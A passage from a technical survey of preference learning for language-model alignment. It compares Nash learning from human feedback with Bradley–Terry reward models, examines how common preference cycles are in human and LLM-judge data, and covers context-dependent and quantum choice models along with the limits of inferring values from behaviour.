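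Even a real cycle between language models would not prove that people's preferences between responses are cyclic. Munos and colleagues show this with responses numbered 1 to 9, where people always prefer the higher number. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 5 times in 9.

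### Image models

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied the approach to Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. Their method, Diff.-NPO, keeps each new model close to both the original model and the previous round's model. A single setting controls the balance between the two, with standard DPO at one extreme and pure self-play at the other. An even balance gave the best overall results.

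On one set of test prompts, Diff.-NPO beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5 percent of comparisons on average, while DPO with freshly generated images did so in 74.8 percent. For the larger SDXL model, the figures were 77.7 and 74.2 percent. Five automatic scoring models, rather than people, selected the training images and judged the results. They ranked eight images per prompt, and the method trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. An average rank is a kind of score, so the training data for a prompt could not contain a preference cycle. The gains therefore support using two anchors during training, but they do not show whether a general preference model would do better than a reward model.

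### Does it matter which responses people compared?

Munos and colleagues also favor general preference models because they depend less on which responses are in the training data. When a Bradley–Terry reward model fits its data as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate against the responses in the data equals its actual average win rate. A response can therefore score higher because the data contain more of the responses it beats.

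Suppose half the responses in the data for the three-way cycle are C and a quarter each are A and B. B gets the highest score because it beats C, the most common response. If the developer trains a policy on these scores and collects new comparisons of its output, B becomes the most common and A gets the highest score. After another round, C would get the highest score. A developer who retrained the reward model after every round could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

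An ideal preference model avoids this, because the share of people who prefer A to B does not depend on how often the pair appears. It also solves the earlier problem in which a near-copy of C made standard reward fitting rank A above B, although 70 percent of people preferred B. The Nash policy always gives B, with or without the copy, because B beats each of the others 70 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues add that developers can keep an existing preference model and extend it with new comparisons, whereas a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes.

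They prove that a reward model depends on the mix of responses whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit people's preferences exactly. Some of that dependence is harmless if only the order of the scores matters, as Sun and Shen argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). But in the near-copy example the order changes, and when preferences form a cycle there is no right order to preserve.

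The preference model's advantage holds exactly only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair. With real data, the preference model will be least accurate on the kinds of pairs that people rarely compared, and training may push the policy towards responses that form such pairs. The argument also depends on the share of people who prefer A to B being the same wherever the pair appears. If annotators see A and B mostly in the morning, or alongside a third response that makes A look better, the preference model will learn a share that reflects those conditions.

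*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how well the policies produced by NLHF and RLHF serve people. It assumes that each person has their own utilities and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, where a parameter β measures how reliably they pick the response they value more. NLHF always achieves at least a fraction proportional to 1/β of the best possible average utility, however the developer samples the pairs of responses. RLHF's shortfall can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

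## How common are preference cycles, and does Nash learning handle them better?

Researchers who favour general preference models often cite preference cycles, which no reward model can represent. The strength of this argument depends on how often cycles occur in real feedback and whether a Nash policy handles them sensibly.

### When scores can match majority preferences

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can match majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. To match them, the model must score A higher than B whenever more than half of people prefer A to B, but the size of the gap doesn't matter. The result therefore covers every way of turning scores into choices, not just Bradley–Terry, provided that no pair is exactly tied.

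No set of scores can fit a preference cycle. If there is no cycle, we can rank the responses so that each beats all the later ones, then assign decreasing scores in that order.

A long cycle always contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. So checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether a reward model can work.

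### Why small panels almost always produce cycles

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three annotators each rank all n responses independently, without ties. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability that the panel's majority votes contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

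Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings produce one with probability 1/18. If they randomly rank 300 responses, divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group independently has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle. The probability that none does is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 percent.

Annotators don't rank responses at random when some are clearly better, so Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, picks the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The constants now depend on the size of the panel and on the range of the weights, which must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are. If the largest weight is four times the smallest, for example,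 an annotator will rank the worst response above the best one 20 percent of the time. This is plausible when all the responses are decent, but not when some are gibberish.

This second model, which statisticians call Plackett–Luce, has an awkward consequence for the argument against reward models. The probability that a random annotator prefers response i to response j is

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

where λ_i and λ_j are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as its score. A reward model could therefore describe the whole population perfectly, and the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. The cycles arise because the majority in a small panel sometimes differs from the majority in the population. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly remove them.

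Liu and colleagues study small panels because developers have a limited number of annotators, while a language model can produce an enormous number of responses. But as Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, each annotator sees only a few of the responses, and only a few annotators see each response, so developers do not have the same three people rank thousands of responses.

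A cycle in the population itself requires a particular pattern of disagreement, such as three groups of equal size with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6 percent of the resulting populations had a cycle. These populations were hypothetical, so we need data to know how often real annotators disagree in this way.

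### Cycles in human votes

Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models, allows a large but indirect test. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 language models. They compared Bradley–Terry with several more flexible statistical models, including a general preference model that can represent cycles.

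The flexible models predicted votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry typically gave about a 35 percent probability to the voter's actual choice, counting a tie as a third option. The flexible models raised this by less than 0.01 percentage points on new votes, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models that were not matched in the training data. If large cycles between language models were common, the general preference model should have improved more on Bradley–Terry.

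Bradley–Terry did, however, generally underestimate how one-sided votes between related models would be. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 percent. Correlated utility draws, as in the nested logit model, can explain this without any cycles, so a poor fit to Bradley–Terry is not by itself evidence of cycles. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this effect, the leaderboard order barely changed.

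*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists a preference cycle in Arena data among three older models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. The cycle did not affect first place, because one model in the data beat all the others. Sampling error can produce such a cycle when models are nearly equal.

Arena compares language models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to one prompt. Cycles between responses could cancel out across prompts. Policies can also form a cycle when responses do not, as in the example from Munos and colleagues, where everyone ranks the responses in the same order. The Arena votes therefore suggest that large cycles between models are rare, but they are much weaker evidence about responses to a single prompt.

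Researchers have also tested preference models on cycles they constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* selects these cycles from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, A may be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. Someone who switched criteria between comparisons could produce this cycle. The test shows whether a preference model can learn such cycles, but not whether annotators produce them.

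### Cycles in language-model judges

Many developers use language models as judges, and researchers have measured how often these judges' preferences form cycles on individual prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare responses from three language models at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the share of prompts for which each judge's preferences broke transitivity.

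| Ability of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First far ahead of second, second far ahead of third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First far ahead, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two similar, third far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs among three responses would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much better. For more than 96 percent of prompts, swapping the order of the responses changed its preference in at least one of the three pairs.

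Position bias does not explain every cycle, because GPT-4 Turbo produced some even on prompts where its preferences stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles. Still, when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 language models. Both judges date from 2023, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

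If most of these cycles are noise, a Nash policy trained on the verdicts would mix responses for no good reason. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. That is reasonable, but methods that assume a consistent order cannot use real cycles, so removing real ones might also improve their results.

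### Adding a cyclic part to the scores

A preference model can also keep the scores and add a separate term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, call this a hybrid reward-cyclic model. The log-odds of preferring A to B are

r_A − r_B + c(A, B)

where r_A and r_B are scores and c(A, B) is the cyclic part, which changes sign when A and B swap places.

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount.

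| Size of cyclic part | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% |

Only the last row shows a preference cycle. In the middle row, the cyclic part changes the probabilities but not the order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also describes this possibility. Adding a cyclic part can therefore improve a model's fit even when no individual's or majority's preferences form a cycle.

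The model gives each response a score and an arrow, and uses the arrows to calculate the cyclic part. In two dimensions, the cyclic part is proportional to the sine of the angle between two responses' arrows. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart then behave like rock, paper and scissors.

The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses only arrows, so it is hard for it to represent a response that beats everything in a cycle. In two dimensions, that response's arrow would have to be less than half a turn ahead of all three arrows in a three-response cycle, and no direction satisfies that. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent such a response. The hybrid model can represent it by giving it a high score.

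The measured gains are modest. With the small language model Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid improved results by 1.23 percent on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid to train language models, starting with the scores and gradually adding the cyclic part. The best result was a 44.75 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for length, well ahead of models trained with Bradley–Terry or arrows alone. These results support a more flexible preference model, but they don't show that it helps because of cycles. The hybrid did particularly well on RewardBench 2's "Ties" category, which involves ties rather than cycles, and its tests on preferences known to contain cycles used synthetic data.

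### The link to maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had studied the same solution, called a maximal lottery, for decades before anyone applied it to language models. This voting rule picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that voters do not, on balance, prefer any other lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that Nash learning approximates this rule.

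We can see the connection by writing M(A,B) for the number of voters who prefer A to B, minus the number who prefer B to A. With N voters and no ties,

P(A over B) = 1/2 + M(A,B) / 2N

Without a penalty, a Nash policy is one that wins at least half the time against every opponent. This is equivalent to having an average margin of zero or more against every opponent, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

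Maura-Rivero and colleagues use five voters to show how the lottery differs from standard reward training. Two voters rank three colours, from best to worst, as red, green, blue, and three rank them as blue, red, green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green changes nobody's view of red and blue, but it changes which colour has the highest average win rate. Red now wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so reward training favours red. Blue still beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the lottery always picks blue. In controlled experiments with language models, RLHF likewise switched to red, while the lottery-based method kept to the majority's choice.

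Blue isn't obviously the better answer. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five voters rank blue last. If those two strongly dislike blue, red may do more good overall. But red came out ahead in reward training because green was in the data, not because the training measured how strongly people feel. With a different third option, blue could have come out ahead.

Adding a response that the lottery would never pick doesn't change its probabilities, but removing one that it sometimes picks can. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery picks each response a third of the time. If we then remove C, it always picks A, so B's share falls from a third to zero even though people's preferences between A and B haven't changed.

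These guarantees also cover only the votes the rule receives. Voters in an election usually see all the candidates, but a preference model has to predict how people would compare responses that no annotator has seen. A good voting rule cannot correct errors in those predictions.

### Is a mixture a good answer?

A Nash policy can seem arbitrary to users, because someone who asks the same question twice may get two conflicting answers with no explanation. Defenders can reply that language models already choose their words partly at random, and that in a cycle, a majority would prefer some other response to any fixed one. This reply works best for matters of taste. Conflicting answers to a factual question would be worse, but most people should prefer the correct answer, and the Nash policy would then always give it.

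If a cycle comes from combining groups with different rankings, personalising the responses may work better than mixing them. In the population with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, an equal mixture gives each person their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A system that knew which group each user belonged to could give everyone their favourite every time.

Mixing also gives minorities only limited protection. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a Nash policy mixes responses only if there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If 51 percent of people prefer A to every alternative, then even if there is a cycle among the other responses, the policy always gives A and the preferences of the other 49 percent have no effect.

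In the Plackett–Luce panels, cycles become common much faster than Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so 100 times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner only about ten times less likely.

Even when the Nash policy mixes responses, it can leave out a popular one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which every comparison splits two to one. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the policy gives each of them a third of the time. D beats A but loses to B and C, and the policy never gives D, although two thirds of people prefer it to A.

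Training can also exploit mistakes in the preference model. If the model wrongly predicts that people prefer confident nonsense to a careful answer, a policy that produces confident nonsense will beat one that answers carefully. Reward models have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer them. But the claim that no policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time holds for the preference model's predictions, and may not hold for people's actual preferences.

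### Letting the second player see the first answer

In Nash learning, each player chooses a policy without seeing the other's response. In a Stackelberg game, the Leader answers first, and the Follower sees that answer before replying.

Suppose people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 65 percent and C to A 55 percent. The Nash policy gives A 37.5 percent of the time, B 12.5 percent and C 50 percent. A Leader that maximizes its win rate against a Follower that sees its answer always gives A, because A wins at least 45 percent of the time against either alternative, while B can drop to 30 percent and C to 35 percent. The Follower then gives C. The Leader doesn't have to choose at random, as the Nash policy does, but 55 percent of people prefer the Follower's answer.

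Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a 2026 method by Pásztor and colleagues, optimizes preferences in this order. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the same structure to find mistakes in preference models. They look for pairs in which people clearly prefer one response but the average prediction of several preference models favours the other.

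Developers cannot ask people about every new pair during training, so they use disagreement between the preference models as a warning sign. The Leader tries to write a response on which the models agree, whatever it is compared with. The Follower sees the response and tries to write an alternative that makes the models disagree as much as possible. Developers can then ask annotators to judge the pairs that cause the most disagreement, and retrain the preference models on their answers.

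Formenti and colleagues tested this in small experiments, with a synthetic judge in place of people. After training, the two players produced more pairs that both caused strong disagreement among the preference models and reversed the judge's preference. The method can miss mistakes that all the models share, since those cause no disagreement. It could support Nash learning, because a policy trained on a more accurate preference model has fewer mistakes to exploit.

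### What Nash learning still assumes

Nash learning still assumes that each pair of responses has one fixed preference probability, so a change in how the developer collects the data can reverse the policy. Suppose 55 percent of annotators prefer A to B when a third response, C, is also on the screen, but only 45 percent do when it isn't. If C appears in 60 percent of the comparisons, the preference model learns a 51 percent preference for A, and a Nash policy choosing only between A and B always gives A. If C appears in 40 percent, the figure drops to 49 percent and the policy always gives B.

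The method also assumes that the probabilities of "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to 100 percent. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 60 percent of the time, they add up to 120 percent, and the proof that some policy wins at least half the time against any other no longer applies. Averaging over both orders brings the total back to 100 percent. But it does not help if an annotator's preference depends on an earlier question, such as whether the answers are accurate, because the preference model has no input for what the annotator has just been thinking about.

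Pairwise data may also predict choices from longer menus poorly. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to choose between two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. In one test, they replaced an unrelated third answer with one from a model closely related to the first answer's. In the data pooled across prompts, this swap raised the odds of choosing the second answer over the first by about a tenth, as if the two related answers were splitting votes. Within single prompts, the increase was only about 3 percent and could have been due to chance, so part of the pooled effect may arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

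They then used only the pairwise choices to estimate how strongly related answers compete, and used those estimates to predict choices among three answers. For three of the four judges, these predictions were worse than predictions that assumed IIA. A preference model could instead take the whole menu as input, but the developer would then have to decide which menu's preferences the Nash policy should follow.

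## Which model captures which effect?

Researchers built random utility models around choices between goods, quantum models around survey questions, and general preference models around comparisons of AI responses. Testing them all on the same feedback shows where they offer competing explanations of the same effect and where they describe different effects.

### One set of feedback

Suppose a chatbot gives three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. A developer asks 1,000 people two yes-or-no questions about response A, "Is it helpful?" and "Is it honest?" Half get the questions in reverse order. The figures are invented, and the effects are larger than real surveys usually find.

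| Answers about A | "Helpful?" first | "Honest?" first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and honest | 72% | 45% |
| Helpful, not honest | 8% | 5% |
| Honest, not helpful | 2% | 5% |
| Neither | 18% | 45% |
| All who say "helpful" | 80% | 50% |
| All who say "honest" | 74% | 50% |

Both ratings depend on which question people answer first. The answers are also non-additive. When people judge honesty first, 50 percent say "yes". When they judge helpfulness first, the shares who then say "yes" to honesty after each helpfulness answer total 72 + 2 = 74 percent.

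Other annotators pick the best response from a menu of two or three.

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| B and C | – | 60% | 40% |
| A and C | 40% | – | 60% |
| All three | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The pairs form a majority cycle, and adding C to the choice between A and B raises B's share from 40 to 50 percent.

### The cycle

Bradley–Terry predicts an even split for every pair, so it misses each rate by ten percentage points. A general random utility model can fit the rates exactly. For example, 80 percent of people could be split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 20 percent equally among the reverse rankings.

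A model can also produce cyclic preferences without dividing people into groups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns a probability distribution over each response's quality, with Bradley–Terry as a special case. Even though the draws for two responses are independent, the preferences can form a cycle, as they can with some sets of dice. A model that gives each response a single score can't produce such a cycle. Suppose A's quality is always 3, B's is 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5, and C's is 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. Then A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent and C beats A 60 percent.

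A general preference model records the three rates. The context-dependent random utility model (CDM), in which each response on the menu raises or lowers the utility of the others, can also fit them. Seshadri and colleagues point out that when every menu is a pair, the CDM is identical to the "blade-chest" model, which Chen and Joachims designed in 2016 for rock-paper-scissors patterns in competitions. On pairwise data, the CDM is therefore a general preference model.

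Quantum probability can reproduce the cycle if each comparison is a separate yes-or-no question, with its "yes" direction 39 degrees from the annotator's belief arrow. But then nothing connects the three comparisons, so the model could fit any other three rates just as easily and doesn't explain the cycle.

### The third response

B gets a larger share of the choices from the longer menu, which violates regularity. A random utility model that matches the pairwise choices can give B at most 40 percent of the choices among all three responses. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pairwise choices gives each response a third.

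The CDM fits all four menus exactly if C adds 0.92 to B's utility and nothing to A's, which raises the odds of B against A from 2:3 to 5:3. This fit is not evidence for the CDM, because the CDM can fit any choices among three options. A general preference model has no input for a third response, so it cannot represent the change. A quantum model could treat the choice among all three as one question with three possible answers, but it would need new directions for those answers, chosen to match the shares.

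The earlier examples of near-copies showed that a third response, C, can also change the learned ranking of A and B without changing anyone's preference between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO has the same weakness. To find a real menu effect, a developer has to offer A and B to one group of people and A, B and C to a similar group.

### The two questions

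A model with one fixed rate for each question fits best when each rate is the average across the two question orders. It then predicts that 65 percent of people will call A helpful and 62 percent will call it honest, whichever question comes first. A random utility model also predicts no order effect, because it assumes that each person has a definite answer to both questions beforehand. The modeller can add question order as an input, but each question needs its own adjustment, because the rate for "helpful" falls when it is asked second and the rate for "honest" rises.

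The simplest quantum model fits the whole table with two angles. If the belief arrow is at 0 degrees, "helpful" is at 26.6 degrees and "honest" is at 45. The probability of a "yes" to the first question is cos²26.6° = 0.80 for "helpful" and cos²45° = 0.50 for "honest". The two "yes" directions are 18.4 degrees apart, so the second answer matches the first 90 percent of the time. An interference term of −24 points accounts for the gap between the "yes" rates for "honest", which are 74 percent when it is asked second and 50 percent when it is asked first.

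The fit is exact because the figures were invented to match the model, and a classical rule fits them equally well. In this rule, people give first answers at rates of 80 and 50 percent, then copy their first answer 90 percent of the time and reverse it otherwise. It produces the same table with three numbers instead of two. Kang proves that if the chances of switching do not depend on the first-place ratings, the QQ equality holds across different ratings only if those chances are the same after either answer and in either order. Both the simplest quantum model with fixed questions and the copying rule belong to this class.

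The data can rule out some other classical explanations. Suppose people copy their first answer 80 percent of the time and otherwise answer the second question afresh. This also gives the correct disagreement rate of 10 percent in both orders. But when the honesty question comes first, 4 percent of people who said "honest" and 16 percent of those who said "not honest" would switch. In the table, 10 percent of each group switch. With 250 people in each group, a developer could probably detect the difference.

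| Model | Order effects | Menu effects | Cycles | Non-additive judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | No | No | No |
| General random utility | Only with order as an input | Only those that respect regularity | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| Context-dependent utility | Only with order as an input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantum probability | Yes | Only by fitting each menu separately | Only by fitting each pair separately | Yes |
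| General preference | Left–right position only | No | Yes | No |

### How much data each model needs

The next table lists the number of free parameters in each model when the model treats every response separately. The quantum row covers the two questions above and assumes one angle for each response's belief arrow, plus one angle between the questions.

| Model | Free numbers for n responses | n = 3 | n = 10 | Data needed |
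|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | n − 1 | 2 | 9 | Enough pairs to connect all the responses |
| General random utility | n! − 1 | 5 | 3,628,799 | Many menus, and still not enough when n > 3 |
| Context-dependent utility | n(n − 1) − 1 | 5 | 89 | Menus of at least two sizes |
| Quantum probability | n + 1 | 4 | 11 | Both question orders |
| General preference | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 45 | Every pair |

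In practice, developers avoid most of this growth by predicting the numbers from the text of the responses, but the data must still include the relevant contexts.

The general random utility model assigns a probability to every possible ranking. With four responses, it has 23 free probabilities, but all the possible menus together provide only 17 independent choice proportions, so different mixtures of rankings can predict exactly the same choices. Limiting the model to a few types of people helps, but Seshadri and colleagues cite a proof that identifying even an equal mixture of two logit models requires menus of two sizes.

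Fitting the CDM also requires choices from menus of the right sizes. With three responses, the pairs and the full menu are enough. With four, the pairs and the full menu provide only nine free proportions for eleven parameters, so the developer must also collect choices from menus of three. Some other models of context-dependent choice need similar data. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that menus of two and three options identify all the parameters of its model, which can then predict choices from an unseen menu of four.

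Developers who collect rankings may already have menus of several sizes. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) applies the CDM to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. A ranking of nine responses then contains choices from menus of nine, eight and so on down to two. Splitting the ranking into pairs discards this information. But the method assumes that people rank from the top down and that responses they have already placed no longer affect their choices.

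The quantum model predicts that people will switch answers equally often for every response they judge, because the angle between "helpful" and "honest" depends only on the questions. With ten responses, the model would have to fit 60 free proportions using eleven angles. If the switching rate varied from response to response, this version of the model would be wrong.

Tests for position bias could miss it if they use only pairs with an obvious winner. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave language models each financial choice twice, with the options' positions swapped, and counted how often the models picked the same position both times. Position mattered more as the options became closer in value.

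### Why one comparison per pair is not enough

Suppose a dataset contains one label for each pair, and the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. A general preference model can fit these labels perfectly by giving each winner a probability of 100 percent, but coin flips would also produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The dataset cannot reveal menu effects, order effects or changes of mind, because it contains no menus of more than two options, no second question and no repeated judgments. Pooling similar pairs from many prompts may reveal a common cycle, but not the effect of a context that never varies.

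More labels from anonymous annotators solve only part of the problem. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that forced choices between two options identify the average preference but not the reason for disagreement. Here are three explanations for why annotators choose A over B 60 percent of the time:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
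|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% |
| 60 percent always pick A, 40 percent always pick B | 48% | 0% |
| 20 percent always pick A, the rest have no view and guess | 48% | 40% |

Anonymous data look the same in all three cases, however many labels the developer collects. Here, the developer can tell the cases apart by asking the same people again. In general, twice the gap between the two disagreement rates measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Letting people answer "no preference" shows directly how many have no view.

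Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who had to decide whether to average out disagreement, personalise the responses or ask for more information. Only a combination of anonymous labels, repeated questions and a "no preference" option reliably led to the right decision. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulation confirms the theory but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

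The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's lasting tendency. Memory would break this assumption. So would the repetition predicted by the quantum model, in which people always give the same answer if asked again immediately. The formula would treat this repetition as a lasting preference, even in someone who had none before the first question. With the helpfulness question in between, the quantum model predicts the same answer about honesty only 82 percent of the time, while someone who remembers their first answer would still repeat it every time. Developers therefore need to vary what comes between repeated questions as well as the time between them.

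### Learning systems based on quantum probability

No published reward model appears to use quantum probability. The closest work either models people's answers to several questions about the same thing or trains a machine-learning system on artificial survey data.

The study closest to the worked example is *Hilbert Space Multidimensional Theory* (2018), by Busemeyer and Wang. They asked 184 people whether anti-smoking advertisements were persuasive, believable, informative and likable. Each person judged 16 advertisements, answering two questions at a time, giving 192 pairs of answers. For 44 people, no single set of probabilities for the four qualities could explain their answers, whereas chance would produce about nine such cases.

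Busemeyer and Wang's model treats "believable" and "informative" as compatible, so a person can judge both at once. It rotates "believable" by one angle to get "persuasive" and "informative" by another to get "likable". Its eight parameters are the two angles and three numbers for each of two types of advertisement. By the Bayesian information criterion, it beat a ten-parameter classical network for 115 of the 184 people. For 158 people, the criterion also favoured keeping the angles the same for both types of advertisement, as the theory predicts.

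The result is encouraging, but Busemeyer and Wang tested only simple classical networks and acknowledge that other classical networks might do better. Their model also predicts that "persuasive" after "believable" is about as likely as "believable" after "persuasive". The data roughly followed this pattern, but departed from it more than the model predicted.

Uprety, Dehdashti and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Dynamic Interactions Between Relevance Dimensions*, studied judgments that are closer to AI feedback. They recruited 300 people to judge whether search results were on topic, and then how clear and reliable they were, with clarity and reliability in either order. For one query, 55 percent of those who found the result on topic called it reliable when asked about reliability right after topic, compared with 37 percent of those who had first said it was hard to understand.

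People who find a text confusing may trust it less, which could explain this difference without quantum probability. A better test is whether asking about clarity changes the overall reliability rating. That rating changed by 4 to 8 percentage points across the three queries, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Uprety and colleagues also calculated the model's four parameters directly from the answers, so the model's match to those answers does not test it.

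The paper's separate check for "quantumness" depends only on the share of people who judge the result to be on topic. The check comes out positive for any share except 0, 50 or 100 percent, so a weighted coin would also pass.

In *An inductive bias from quantum mechanics* (2023), Gili, Alonso and Schuld trained a generative model on up to five yes-or-no questions. The model, a quantum circuit simulated on an ordinary computer, makes one adjustable measurement per question. Changing the question order rearranges the measurements, so the same parameters cover every order. With N questions and q quantum bits, the model has N(4q − 1) parameters, while the number of possible orders grows much faster with N and reaches 120 for five questions.

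Gili and colleagues trained the model on some orders and tested it on others. Training reduced its errors on the orders left out of training, but they stayed well above its errors on the training orders. The answers were artificial, generated by a simple classical rule that moved each rating according to its distance from the previous one. A classical model with the same rule could therefore learn the data too, and Gili and colleagues did not claim an advantage over classical methods.

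Two more recent papers use the mathematics for other purposes. Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes or Heisenberg*, derive a neural network for perception and memory in which each label the network produces changes its internal state and so affects later labels. Bagley and Khoshnan (2025), in *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics*, suggest using quantum probability to infer human values for AI alignment. Their system would estimate a person's mental state and how each question changes it, then choose the question likely to be most informative. They give equations but do not train or test a system.

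### Combining the models with a Nash policy

A Nash policy is a rule for choosing outputs once a developer has a set of preference probabilities. The comparison table leaves out Nash policies because they don't describe how people make judgments. Random utility and quantum models describe how people produce the judgments behind those probabilities, so a developer can combine either kind of model with Nash learning. Formenti and colleagues also treat estimating preferences and optimizing a policy as separate steps.

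For example, the developer could fit a CDM to the choices above and use it to predict preferences in different contexts. When people see only two responses at a time, the preferences form an even cycle, and the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. When people see all three, they choose B, A and C in a ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. The cycle disappears, and a Nash policy based on the pairwise ratios always gives B. If someone extended a quantum model to comparisons, it could predict the effects of question order, such as which response people would prefer after a question about honesty.

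## Can a stable reward be recovered from context-dependent judgments?

A model that predicts every choice an annotator makes may still not reveal what the annotator wants. Someone who picks a confident answer over a careful one may value confidence, or may value accuracy and mistake confidence for it. To recover a stable reward, a developer has to separate people's values from the habits, moods and mistakes that also affect their choices.

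### Many combinations of values and biases fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that what a person values cannot be recovered from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

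Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B 73 percent of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 point more than B | Usually picks the better response | 73% |
| B is worth 1 point more than A | Usually picks the worse response | 73% |
| Both are worth the same | Follows a habit that favours A | 73% |

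In the Bradley–Terry formula, the second annotator has a score gap of −1 and a rationality coefficient of −1, and the two minus signs cancel. More observations would not resolve the ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

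Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third can be simpler than either, because a program that already contains the person's behaviour doesn't have to include their values.

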